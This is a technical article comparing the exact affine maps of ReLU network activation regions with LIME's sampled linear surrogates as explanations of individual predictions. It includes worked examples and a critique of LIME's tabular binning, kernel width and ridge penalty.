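# Exact region-wise linear maps and sampled local surrogates such as LIME as explanations of ReLU networks

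## Two ways to explain one prediction of a ReLU network

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network in which each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks are among the most common in machine learning. The input space divides into finitely many regions, and on each region the network computes an affine function, which is a constant plus the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its own fixed slope.

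This gives two ways to explain why the network produced a certain output for a certain input. Someone with the network's weights can find the flat piece that contains the input and report its exact slopes. Someone without the weights can run the network on many nearby inputs and fit a single linear model to the outputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a prominent example of this sampling approach. Both methods give one number for each input feature, but for the same prediction these numbers can differ considerably, even in sign.

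### What a linear explanation should tell its user

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, defines explaining a prediction as presenting words or pictures that show how the parts of the input relate to the output. In its example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight. A doctor can compare those weights with what she knows about flu and decide whether to trust the model.

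*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a model that sets a loan applicant's interest rate at 8%. The explanation codes each yes-or-no condition as +1 if the applicant meets it and −1 if not. It gives "debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%" a weight of −0.03 and "credit history of at least ten years" a weight of −0.11. The applicant meets the first condition and fails the second, so the contributions are −0.03 and +0.11, which add up to 0.08. The low debt ratio takes three percentage points off the rate, and the short credit history adds eleven. A list of the two relevant features would not show that they have opposite effects.

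The contributions in this explanation add up to the rate that the model set for the applicant. Koriche and colleagues require every explanation to meet this condition, which they call anchoring, and they report that LIME systematically deviates from it. The explanation also gives slopes, which describe how the output would change if the input were different. These are of little use until the user knows the range of inputs over which they hold.

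Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make that last point precise in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They argue that an explanation should narrow down the possible functions more than the prediction alone does. Suppose a user knows only that the function is differentiable, and receives its value and slopes at one input. The set of functions that fit both is just as complex, by a standard measure from learning theory, as the set that fits the value alone, because the function can bend immediately outside that point. The slopes become informative if the user also knows that the function has small gradients and little curvature, or if the provider attests that the explanation holds throughout some neighbourhood. A linear explanation therefore needs slopes, an intercept and a statement of where they apply, but in practice the user often gets only the slopes.

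### Units, patterns, regions and logits

A ReLU unit computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus the constant. When z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0.

The activation pattern of an input is the list of which units are on and which are off for that input. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write it as a string of ones and zeros, one digit for each hidden unit. All the inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Within a region, each unit that is on copies its sum and each unit that is off outputs zero, so the network only multiplies by constants and adds. The output is therefore exactly an affine function of the input, called the region map. Multiplying the weights through layer by layer gives its slopes and intercept.

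Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. While the on/off pattern is fixed, each unit's sum is an affine function of the input, so requiring that unit to be on or off confines the input to one side of a flat boundary. The region is the set of inputs that meet all these requirements. Much of the literature calls such a region a convex polytope, but *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) defines a polytope as bounded, and some regions are unbounded.

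The number of regions grows quickly, but far more slowly than the number of conceivable patterns. Sudjianto and colleagues find 22 regions in a network with two inputs and six hidden units, which has 64 conceivable patterns. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reports 266 patterns for a trained network with two inputs and 22 hidden units, out of more than four million conceivable ones.

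A classifier's last step turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, using the sigmoid function for two classes and its generalisation, softmax, for more. The logit is exactly affine on a region, but the probability is not, because the sigmoid is a curve. Raising a two-class logit from 0 to 0.1 raises the probability from 0.500 to 0.525, whereas raising it from 1.5 to 1.6 raises the probability only from 0.818 to 0.832.

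Logits are still easy to interpret. The difference between two classes' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a feature with a positive slope in that difference favours the first class over the second, as Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues defined it, explains the probability. A fair comparison with a region map has to apply both methods to the same quantity, because otherwise some of the disagreement will come from the sigmoid rather than the regions. A network that predicts a number, such as an interest rate, usually has no final sigmoid, so its output is already affine on each region.

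### An example with six regions and three functions

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden layer of four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁)  
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁)  
h₃ = ReLU(x₂)  
h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − 1)

Its output, which we can take to be a logit, is

f(x₁, x₂) = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − 3·h₄.

The units h₁ and h₂ depend on x₁. Their difference h₁ − h₂ always equals x₁, because it is x₁ − 0 when x₁ is positive and 0 − (−x₁) when x₁ is negative. The other two units depend on x₂. When x₂ is below 0, both are off and x₂ has no effect on the output. Between 0 and 1, only h₃ is on, and the output has a slope of 1 in x₂. Above 1, h₄ is also on and adds a slope of −3, so the total slope is −2.

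Four units allow sixteen patterns on paper. Since h₄ cannot be on while h₃ is off, and h₁ and h₂ cannot both be on, seven of the sixteen never occur. Of the other nine, six occupy a region with some area:

| Region | Pattern (h₁ h₂ h₃ h₄) | Region map |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | 1 0 0 0 | x₁ |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | 0 1 0 0 | x₁ |
| x₁ > 0, 0 < x₂ < 1 | 1 0 1 0 | x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ < 0, 0 < x₂ < 1 | 0 1 1 0 | x₁ + x₂ |
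| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 1 | 1 0 1 1 | x₁ − 2x₂ + 3 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 1 | 0 1 1 1 | x₁ − 2x₂ + 3 |

The network computes three affine functions across the six regions. Crossing the line x₁ = 0 switches two units but leaves the function unchanged. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that, in ReLU networks generally, the area on which the network follows one affine function can be larger than a single activation region.

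Stargalla and colleagues give a test for when this happens in a network with one hidden layer. For units that switch on or off at the same boundary, each unit's sum is a multiple c of one common expression, and a is the unit's weight in the output. The bend disappears exactly when the products a·c have the same total for the units with positive c as for those with negative c. On the line x₁ = 0, the common expression is x₁. There h₁ has a = 1 and c = 1, and h₂ has a = −1 and c = −1, so both products are 1 and the bend cancels. On x₂ = 0, h₃ is the only unit and its product is 1, so the totals differ and the bend stays. The bend on x₂ = 1 also stays, because h₄ is the only unit there.

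The number of "linear regions" in the network therefore depends partly on the definition, and Stargalla and colleagues find six non-equivalent definitions in use. Grouping inputs by function gives three regions here. Counting the patterns that cover some area gives six. Counting every pattern that occurs gives nine, because h₁ and h₂ are both off on the line x₁ = 0, which adds one more pattern in each of the three bands of x₂. These three extra patterns hardly matter for explaining predictions, but it does matter that the pattern can change without changing the explanation.

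The function is continuous, so neighbouring maps have the same value at their common boundary, though their slopes differ. For instance, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂ + 3 both equal x₁ + 1 at x₂ = 1.

### Two explanations of the output 1.5

For the input (1, 0.5), the hidden units output 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, and the network outputs 1 − 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5, a logit that corresponds to a probability of about 0.82. The input lies in the band between the lines x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, at a distance of 0.5 from each.

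The weights give the region map x₁ + x₂, with a slope of 1 for each feature and an intercept of zero. The contributions, 1 from x₁ and 0.5 from x₂, add up to the output, so this explanation meets the anchoring condition automatically. Chu and colleagues built a method called OpenBox on this idea. They present the coefficients of the region map as the features that decide the prediction. They aim for exactness, meaning that the explaining model is mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistency, meaning that similar inputs receive similar explanations. In the example, the map is exact everywhere in its band, however far one moves along x₁. Outside the band it can be badly wrong. At (1, 2) it gives 3, while the network outputs 0. Users could tell that the map does not apply there if they were given the inequalities that define the region along with the slopes.

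The sampling route draws inputs around (1, 0.5), queries the network at each of them and fits one linear model to the outputs, with LIME giving nearer samples more weight. It works for any model and needs no access to the weights. If every sample falls between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, an ordinary least-squares fit also returns x₁ + x₂, so the two explanations coincide. Cong and colleagues illustrate the two possible cases with two inputs. The neighbourhood of one lies wholly inside a linear region, where a linear model can match the network perfectly. The neighbourhood of the other crosses a boundary, so no linear model can match the network throughout it. When samples around (1, 0.5) fall beyond both boundaries, the fitted slope for x₂ combines the slopes 0, 1 and −2, and it is negative if the neighbourhood is wide enough. A negative slope implies that the output falls as x₂ rises. The output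 does fall, from 1.5 to 0, when x₂ increases from 0.5 to 2, but a small increase from 0.5 raises it.

The two explanations can differ without either being mistaken. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that gradients and sampled surrogates are both linear approximations of the same function, but use different neighbourhoods and different measures of error. The gradient, which for a ReLU network is the slope of the region's linear map, is the approximation obtained as the neighbourhood shrinks to a point. On this view, asking which explanation is best makes sense only for a specified neighbourhood.

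Three questions remain about the two explanations. Which is more faithful to the network, both at the explained input and across the inputs around it? Which is more stable when the method is rerun on the same input or applied to a similar one? Is it an error to mix several regions into one set of slopes? On a standard test set of two interlocking crescents, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) found that LIME drew similar boundaries for quite different inputs, and that these were closer to the overall shape of the classifier's boundary than to its local direction. This is a defect if the user wants the local direction, but it may be what the user needs when considering a larger change to the input.

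## The exact affine map of a region

To find an input's region map, we run the network once to get the activation pattern, then multiply some matrices. Chu and colleagues derive the formula for this map as part of OpenBox, and Sudjianto and colleagues derive the same formula in different notation.

### Multiplying through the layers

Take a network with two hidden layers. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W₁ and adds a vector of constants b₁, called biases, which gives the weighted sums z₁ = W₁x + b₁. ReLU then acts on each sum separately. It multiplies the sum by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if the unit is off. For this particular input, then, ReLU does the same as a matrix S₁ that has the layer's activation pattern on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The second layer receives S₁z₁ and repeats the procedure, and the output layer does the same without a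 ReLU:

z₂ = W₂S₁z₁ + b₂  
f(x) = W₃S₂z₂ + b₃

Substituting each line into the next gives f(x) = Ax + k, where

A = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁  
k = W₃S₂W₂S₁b₁ + W₃S₂b₂ + b₃.

The matrix A holds the slopes, with one row for each output, and k is the intercept. Each bias reaches k through all the layers above it, so the bias of a unit that is off contributes nothing to it. A deeper network adds more factors of the same kind.

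Each feature's slope in A is also a sum over the routes from that feature to the output that pass only through units that are on. Each route contributes the product of the weights along it. If every unit in some layer is off, no route remains, so all the slopes are zero and the network outputs a constant throughout the region. Sudjianto and colleagues call such an activation pattern trivial. The zero slopes are correct, though a user may find that explanation unhelpful.

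Chu and colleagues derive the map for any activation function made of straight pieces, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of zero. The diagonal of S then holds the slope of the piece each unit is on, and any constant in that piece contributes to the intercept.

The example network has only one hidden layer, so its map is A = W₂S₁W₁. This is the calculation at (1, 0.5):

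| Unit | Weights on x₁, x₂ | Bias | Sum at (1, 0.5) | Slope of ReLU | Output weight | Added to the slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| h₂ | −1, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| h₃ | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| h₄ | 0, 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −3 | (0, 0) |

The last column sums to (1, 1), and the intercept is 0 because the only unit with a non-zero bias, h₄, is off. The region's map is therefore x₁ + x₂. At (1, 2), h₄ is also on, so x₂ has two active paths to the output, with weight products 1 and −3, and its slope is 1 + (−3) = −2. The bias of h₄ now adds (−3) × (−1) = 3 to the intercept.

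### The inequalities that bound the region

The same algebra completes the argument that regions are convex. The first layer's sums are affine functions of x everywhere. Where the first layer's pattern is fixed, the second layer's sums are also affine in x, with z₂ = W₂S₁W₁x + W₂S₁b₁ + b₂, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. For a given pattern across all layers, each unit therefore contributes one linear inequality in x, and every input with that pattern satisfies all of them.

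The proof also needs the converse, that an input satisfying all the inequalities has the pattern. The first layer's inequalities guarantee the right pattern in the first layer, so the formula for z₂ is correct for this input. The second layer's inequalities then guarantee the right pattern in the second layer, and so on up to the output. The region is therefore exactly the set of inputs that satisfy the inequalities. The points that satisfy any one inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary and form a convex set. The overlap of convex sets is convex, so the region is convex. Chu and colleagues count two inequalities per unit because a piece of a general activation function can have two ends, but a ReLU piece has only one, so one inequality per unit is enough.

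For the input (1, 0.5) the four units give:

h₁ on: x₁ > 0  
h₂ off: −x₁ ≤ 0  
h₃ on: x₂ > 0  
h₄ off: x₂ − 1 ≤ 0

The second inequality follows from the first, so it is redundant. The region is the half-strip where x₁ > 0 and 0 < x₂ ≤ 1.

OpenBox removes redundant inequalities with a standard algorithm, and sometimes very few are left. Chu and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units to tell pictures of ankle boots from pictures of bags, and forced its weights to be sparse and non-negative. This constraint left the network with 3 patterns in all, against 78 for an ordinary network of the same size. Two inequalities bound the region that holds 7,988 of its 8,000 training images. The coefficients of the remaining inequalities show which features place an input in the region. In this network, one inequality picks out pixels typical of boots and the other pixels typical of bags.

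The regions of a deeper network are convex even though the boundaries of its units can bend. The 22-region network of Sudjianto and colleagues has two units in its first hidden layer, which compute the sums u and v, and four units in its second. Where u and v are both positive, one of the second-layer units switches on at the line u + v/4 = 0.3. Where v is negative, the first layer outputs zero in its place, so the same unit switches on at u = 0.3. This unit's boundary is therefore a bent line, but it bends only where it meets a first-layer boundary, so it is straight within every region. The first layer cuts the plane into four quadrants, which the second layer cuts into 11, 5, 5 and 1 pieces. The network is constant in the undivided quadrant, where both first-layer units are off.

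### What the gradient leaves out

Inside a region, each row of A is the gradient of one output. Deep-learning software computes gradients by backpropagation, which multiplies the same masked matrices starting from the output, so one backward pass per output gives the corresponding row of A. This fails only at inputs exactly on a boundary where the function bends. The gradient does not exist there, and the software returns a value set by convention.

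The gradient of a ReLU network's logit with respect to the input therefore gives the slopes of the region map. The intercept is the output minus the slopes times the input, which in the example is 1.5 − (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) = 0. ReLU networks without biases do not need this step, because the gradient times the input already equals the output. Golden (2025) recounts in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* that earlier work on image denoising used such networks.

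The gradient gives the slopes but not the boundaries of the region where they apply. Finding those boundaries requires every hidden unit's sum written as a function of the input. OpenBox computes these expressions layer by layer because it multiplies the matrices starting from the input, whereas a backward pass from the output never computes them.

Inputs can also be grouped by activation pattern. Two loan applicants with the same pattern have the same slopes and intercept, and so does every hypothetical applicant on the straight line between them, because the inputs that share a pattern form a convex region. Equal gradients at the two applicants would not establish this, because the slopes could change and then change back between them. All of this analysis requires access to the weights, and a user without them has to recover the map from queries.

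### The cost, and which regions to list

Finding the pattern takes about as much computation as running the network. Building the map from the input end takes more, because OpenBox passes a matrix through every later layer, with one column for each feature and one for the intercept, while an ordinary run passes a single vector. The boots-and-bags network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, and 2 outputs. By the formulas of Chu and colleagues, each image takes 6,288 multiplications for the pattern and 15,700 for the map and the inequalities. They summarise the total computation as proportional to the number of training inputs times the number of features, which treats the network's size as a constant. A wide network needs much more computation per input, because each later layer adds the product of two neighbouring widths multiplied by one more than the number of features.

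OpenBox goes through the training inputs one at a time, computes each one's activation pattern, and builds and stores a map only when the pattern is new. It can add more regions later if new inputs fall in them. Sudjianto and colleagues also use the training data to find regions instead of listing them all, because the number of possible regions grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Even this shorter list can be very long. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on about 7,900 credit records from the company FICO, each with 35 features. The records fell into 7,423 different regions, so most were alone in their region. 98.2% of the regions contained either a single record or records of only one class. The maps of such regions still describe the network exactly, but Sudjianto and colleagues doubt their reliability as models of the data and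 attribute the problem to networks with far more parameters than the task needs. To address this, they merge small regions into larger neighbours, which simplifies the network but gives up exact agreement with the original.

By contrast, in another of Chu and colleagues' constrained networks, which distinguished coats from pullovers, one region held more than 98% of the training images, and a single map explained nearly every prediction. How local a region's map is therefore depends on the network and how it was trained, and a user cannot tell from the slopes alone.

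### How far the exactness reaches

The map is exact up to the edge of its region. The distance from an input to a unit's boundary is the absolute value of the unit's sum divided by the length of that sum's gradient with respect to the input. At (1, 0.5), this distance is 1 for h₁ and h₂ and 0.5 for h₃ and h₄. The nearest boundary is 0.5 away, so the map stays exact for any change to the input smaller than that. Larger changes can also keep it exact in some directions, such as along x₁.

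Within a region, the affine map gives the logit exactly, but the probability is a curved function of the input. Chu and colleagues call the output after softmax piecewise linear, although their own formula applies softmax to an affine function. In the example, the slope of the probability equals the slope of the logit times p(1 − p), where p is the probability. This is about 0.149 for each feature at (1, 0.5) and about 0.028 at (3, 0.5), which is in the same region and has the same map. With more than two classes, a change that raises one class's logit can lower that class's probability if it raises another class's logit faster. The decision boundary between two classes is still flat within a region, because two probabilities are equal exactly when their logits are.

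These exact affine maps require a piecewise linear activation function. Many language models instead use smooth functions such as Swish, z · sigmoid(z), whose slope changes continuously. They also use attention, which mixes information from different words using softmax weights. A network built from these parts generally has no regions on which it is affine, which leaves only a linear description at a single input.

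Golden constructs one such description by freezing the curved factors at the values they take for a given text. The resulting matrix reproduces the outputs of models such as Llama 3 with a relative error of about one in a million, but only for that text. It also differs from the gradient. For Swish at z = 1, the frozen factor is 0.73, while the slope is 0.93. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) analyse a tool from the AI company Anthropic that averages gradients inside a language model over many prompts and word positions. They point out that each gradient holds only near its own input and that the average need not behave like any of them.

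### Re3, a recent implementation

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, implement the region map in a toolkit called Re3 (ReLU Region Reasoning). For a single input, Re3 computes the same map as OpenBox. They claim that Re3 takes less computation because OpenBox enumerates all regions, but the OpenBox algorithm does not do this. Re3's more useful contribution is a set of measurements of what the regions look like in trained networks.

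Barua and colleagues used five tabular datasets: iris flowers, wheat seeds, phone motion sensors, a diabetes survey with 253,680 entries, and 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not. They trained small networks on each, with one hidden layer of 8 units, two layers of 8 and 4, or three layers of 16, 8 and 4. The maps always reproduced the network's predictions. The algebra guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the code is correct. The maps were also identical on every rerun, unlike LIME's explanations.

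On the email data, the training set fell into 195 regions with one hidden layer and 1,981 with three. In the three-layer network, the test emails fell into 507 regions, and nearly half of those (235) contained no training email, so in practice maps must be added as new inputs arrive. With one hidden layer, only 6 of 139 test regions were new. Barua and colleagues also trained networks directly on the pixels of handwritten digits and found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, almost one for each image they analysed. Putting convolutional layers, which extract visual features, in front of the network cut the number by half or more. But Re3 treats those layers as fixed preprocessing, so its slopes then refer to 128 extracted features rather than pixels.

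They also measured how far an input can move before its map stops applying. For the iris network with one hidden layer, 26.7% of the test flowers were more than 0.5 from the nearest boundary, in units of each feature's standard deviation. Their figures for deeper networks are harder to interpret, because Re3 divides a unit's sum by the length of that unit's own weights. This gives the distance in the input space for the first layer, but for later layers it gives a distance in the space of the previous layer's outputs, which can be quite different. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(10x) and the next subtracts 5 from the result and applies ReLU again. At x = 0.4, Re3's formula gives 0.4 for the first unit and 1 for the second, so the reported safe distance is 0.4. But the second unit switches on at x = 0.5, only 0.1 away. Dividing by the length of the unit's slopes with respect to the input corrects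 the error, and the layer-by-layer derivation supplies those slopes.

Re3 also reports each feature's contribution to the probability, and Barua and colleagues describe these contributions as exact. They multiply each logit contribution by the derivative of softmax at the input. In the example at (1, 0.5), this turns the logit contributions of 1 and 0.5 into about 0.149 and 0.075, which add up to 0.22, while the probability is 0.82. The derivative is exact, but it gives the slope of softmax only at that input. To get contributions that add up to the output, a user has to take them from the logit and include the intercept.

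## How LIME builds its linear model

The coefficients LIME fits to its sampled queries can differ from the slopes of the region map for several reasons, only one of which involves regions.

### From one input to a regression

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the model to explain, L is the error that g makes in predicting f's outputs, π gives nearby inputs more weight in that error, and Ω measures how complex g is. The definition also allows decision trees and rule lists, but they use linear models with at most K non-zero coefficients.

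LIME's linear model uses interpretable features, each either 1 or 0, instead of the network's own inputs. For a text, each feature records whether a certain word is present. For an image, it records whether a superpixel (a contiguous patch of similar pixels) is visible. For the input being explained, every feature is 1. To make a sample, LIME randomly chooses how many features to keep and which ones, and sets the rest to 0. It then converts the ones and zeros back into a text or image and records the probability that the network gives to the class in question.

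Each sample gets the weight exp(−D²/ν²), where D is its distance from the explained input and ν is the kernel width. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so LIME selects K features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. It then fits a linear model to those features by weighted least squares. Most of the running time goes to querying the explained model. In 2016, using 5,000 samples to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

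Each coefficient in LIME's linear model estimates how much the presence of a word adds to the predicted probability. The LIME developers' introduction to their software, which uithub reproduces with the code, gives the example of a classifier that assigns a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism. LIME gives the word "Host" a coefficient of 0.14 and "NNTP" a coefficient of 0.12, both from the message header. Deleting the two words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

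The choice of features also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro. No selection of superpixels can explain that prediction, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

### The defaults for tables and images

The software differs from the 2016 paper in several details. The documentation of LIME gives most of the defaults for tables of numbers, and the code gives those for images:

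| Setting | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature | Value is in the same quartile bin as the explained input's | Superpixel is visible |
| Sampling | Random bin for each feature, then a random value in it | Each superpixel on or off with equal probability |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine |
| Kernel width ν | 0.75√d, for d features | 0.25 |
| Features in the explanation | At most 10 | In practice, all |
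| Ridge penalty | 1 | 1 |

The kernel width for tabular data appears in the code excerpt in Snyk's *How to use lime* and in the comments of the code copied in Hugging Face's *lime tabular*. The code computes the weights as exp(−D²/(2ν²)), so for the same ν, the weights fall to a given value at about 1.4 times the distance they would under the paper's formula.

For tabular data, the software needs training data, which it uses to split each feature into four bins at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. To make a sample, it picks a bin for each feature, then draws a value from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training values in that bin, cut off at the bin's edges. The network receives these values, while the regression receives a one for each feature whose value is in the same bin as the explained input's and a zero for each other feature.

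The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. The lasso is now optional. If the user asks for more than six features, the software fits a model to all available features with a weak penalty and keeps those with the largest coefficients. For six or fewer, it repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit.

This procedure differs from the region map in three ways. The samples fall in other activation regions, the features are ones and zeros instead of the original values, and the penalty, feature selection and limited number of samples make the fit less accurate. Critics of LIME often conflate these differences, but only the first involves averaging across regions.

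### Tabular samples come from the whole training range

For texts and images, LIME samples around the explained input, as Ribeiro et al. (2016) describe, because every sample is a partly hidden version of the original. That description is misleading for tables. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out that the default tabular version, which sorts feature values into bins, draws its samples without using the exact values of the explained input. The samples cover the whole range of the training data, and each feature varies independently of the others, even if the two are strongly correlated in the data. Turning off the binning does not move the samples closer to the input, since according to the documentation the software then draws from a normal distribution with the training data's mean and standard deviation.

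Only the weights can therefore make the explanation local, and with the default width they have little effect. In the binned version, the squared distance is the number of features, out of d, that fall in a different bin from the explained input's. On average that is three-quarters of the features, which gives a weight of exp(−0.75d/1.125d), or about 0.51. The weights range from 1 for a sample that matches in every feature to 0.41 for one that differs in every feature. These figures don't depend on d, because the squared width grows in proportion to it. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), which is slightly larger than the 0.75√d in the code and would make the weights even more equal.

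With the bins off, the weights also leave the neighbourhood off-centre. Normal samples around the training mean μ with standard deviation s, weighted by their distance from the explained input x, behave like samples from a normal distribution centred at

(ν²μ + s²x) / (ν² + s²),

a formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derive in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), their first paper on LIME. For ten features with a standard deviation of 1, the default width gives ν² = 5.625. The centre then lies only 15% of the way from the training mean to the explained input. The fit mostly describes the network's behaviour around an average input.

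Samples spread this widely will usually fall in other regions. In the credit network of Sudjianto and colleagues, most applicants in the training data were alone in their region, so few if any of LIME's 5,000 samples would share a region with the applicant whose prediction it explains. The software's list of planned improvements includes better ways to sample around a data point in a table, and alternatives to binning.

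### A bin's coefficient is a difference between averages

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients of the default tabular version converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, if the fit has no ridge penalty and keeps all the features. Rearranging their formula shows that the limit for each feature is the weighted average output over samples in the same bin as the explained input for that feature, minus the weighted average over samples in the other bins.

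For a linear model the result is simpler still. If the model's slope for feature j is λⱼ, then LIME's coefficient is

βⱼ = λⱼ × (mean of feature j in the input's bin − average of its means in the other bins).

The coefficient is proportional to the slope, and it is zero for a feature the model ignores. Garreau and von Luxburg consider both properties desirable. But the factor multiplying the slope depends on the input's bin and can be negative.

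The example network with the output f = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − 3·h₄ shows the effect. Its slope for x₁ is 1 everywhere. Its output is also a sum of one function of x₁ and one function of x₂, and Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME then computes each feature's coefficient from that feature's part alone. Suppose that the training values of x₁ are spread evenly from −4 to 4, and that LIME explains the logit:

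| Bin containing x₁ | Mean in that bin | Average of the other three means | Exact slope | LIME's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| −2 to 0 | −1 | 0.33 | 1 | −1.33 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | −0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 to 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

At x₁ = −1 the coefficient is negative, although raising x₁ always raises the output. The coefficient correctly shows that the output is on average 1.33 lower in this bin than in the others, but a user who reads it as a slope will wrongly conclude that raising x₁ lowers the output. The function is a single straight line in x₁, so crossing between regions does not cause the negative sign.

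The coefficient can also fall close to zero when the model's slope is not zero. Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to a linear model with ten features, using training values spread evenly from −10 to 10 and an input near the middle of the range. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins but all close to zero with five, because the middle bin's mean then equals the average of the other four. A linear model has only one region, so any distortion LIME introduces there must come from the recoding or the fitting. Results like this one are good evidence against binning, but not against averaging across regions.

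Binning also explains part of the failure of anchoring that Koriche and colleagues report. Two inputs that share all their bins have the same representation in the regression, so they receive the same explanation and the same predicted output, apart from sampling noise. The network's outputs for the two inputs generally differ, so the linear model cannot match both. The software calculates the linear model's prediction for the explained input, which a user can compare with the network's output, and R², a standard measure of fit.

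LIME recodes superpixels in a similar way. In the 2016 paper, it hides a superpixel by turning it grey, while the current code replaces it with its own mean colour. If a network were affine over all the images LIME generates, the current code would give each superpixel a coefficient equal to the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's slope times its difference from the mean colour. A superpixel of one uniform colour would get a coefficient of zero however steep the slopes, because hiding it would leave the image unchanged. If the code used grey instead, the same superpixel could get a large coefficient.

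LIME also makes large changes to the image. A typical sample hides half of the superpixels and still has a weight of about 0.5 at the default kernel width. A user may learn which parts of the picture matter from the network's behaviour on such images, but will learn little about how it responds to small changes in individual pixels.

### What the kernel width changes

When the binned version of LIME explains a linear model, the kernel width has no effect on the coefficients, as the formula above shows. The width also cancels out of Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the coefficients when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, as the example network is.

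When features interact, the width can change the sign of a coefficient. Suppose a model has two features, and moving x₁ into the explained input's bin raises the output by 2 if x₂ is also in the input's bin for x₂, but lowers it by 1 otherwise. LIME's coefficient for x₁ is a weighted average of these two effects. With a very large width, samples with x₂ in the input's bin have a quarter of the total weight, so the coefficient is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25. As the width shrinks, these samples get a larger share of the weight, and the coefficient rises towards 2. It changes sign at a width of about 1.1, close to the default of 1.06 for two features.

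Garreau and von Luxburg found such a sign change in practice. They trained a kernel regressor, a smooth non-linear model, on data about wines and ran LIME 100 times at each of a range of widths. One of the four coefficients they plotted was negative at some widths and positive at others. They recommend large widths, where the coefficients stabilize, and consider the default width satisfactory. But at large widths all the samples have nearly equal weight, so only the choice of bins remains local.

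They also state that every coefficient goes to zero as the width goes to zero. This does not follow from their formula, which covers fits without a penalty. For a linear model, the formula does not contain the width, so the coefficient should stay the same however small the width becomes. The zeros in their experiments come from the ridge penalty, which they left at its default of 1. At a small width, the samples outside the input's bin have almost no total weight, so the penalty outweighs their contribution to the fit. With one feature, four bins and 5,000 samples, the penalty reduces the coefficient to 56% of its unpenalised value at a width of 0.25, and to about 1% at a width of 0.2.

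Garreau and von Luxburg's first paper describes another way for a coefficient to vanish, in a simplified LIME that weights samples by their actual distance from the explained input instead of by the number of features in different bins. For the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that have no effect, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was close to zero while that of x₁ was not. Their second paper shows that in the default version, changing the width cannot remove a feature of a linear model, although changing the number of bins can. The first result is therefore not evidence against the standard software's explanations of linear models.

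### Penalty, selection and sample size

At the default width, the ridge penalty has little effect on binned tabular data. With ten features, it shrinks each coefficient by about 0.2%. Garreau and von Luxburg compared penalties of 0, 1 and 1,000 on a linear model with 5,000 samples, and only the largest had a visible effect. The penalty becomes a serious problem when the regression uses the original values and the samples lie very close to the explained input, because the differences between inputs are then tiny compared with the penalty.

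Feature selection hides features from the user. In tabular LIME, it has little effect on the remaining coefficients because LIME samples each feature independently. Two features with similar coefficients can swap places on the list between runs because the samples differ.

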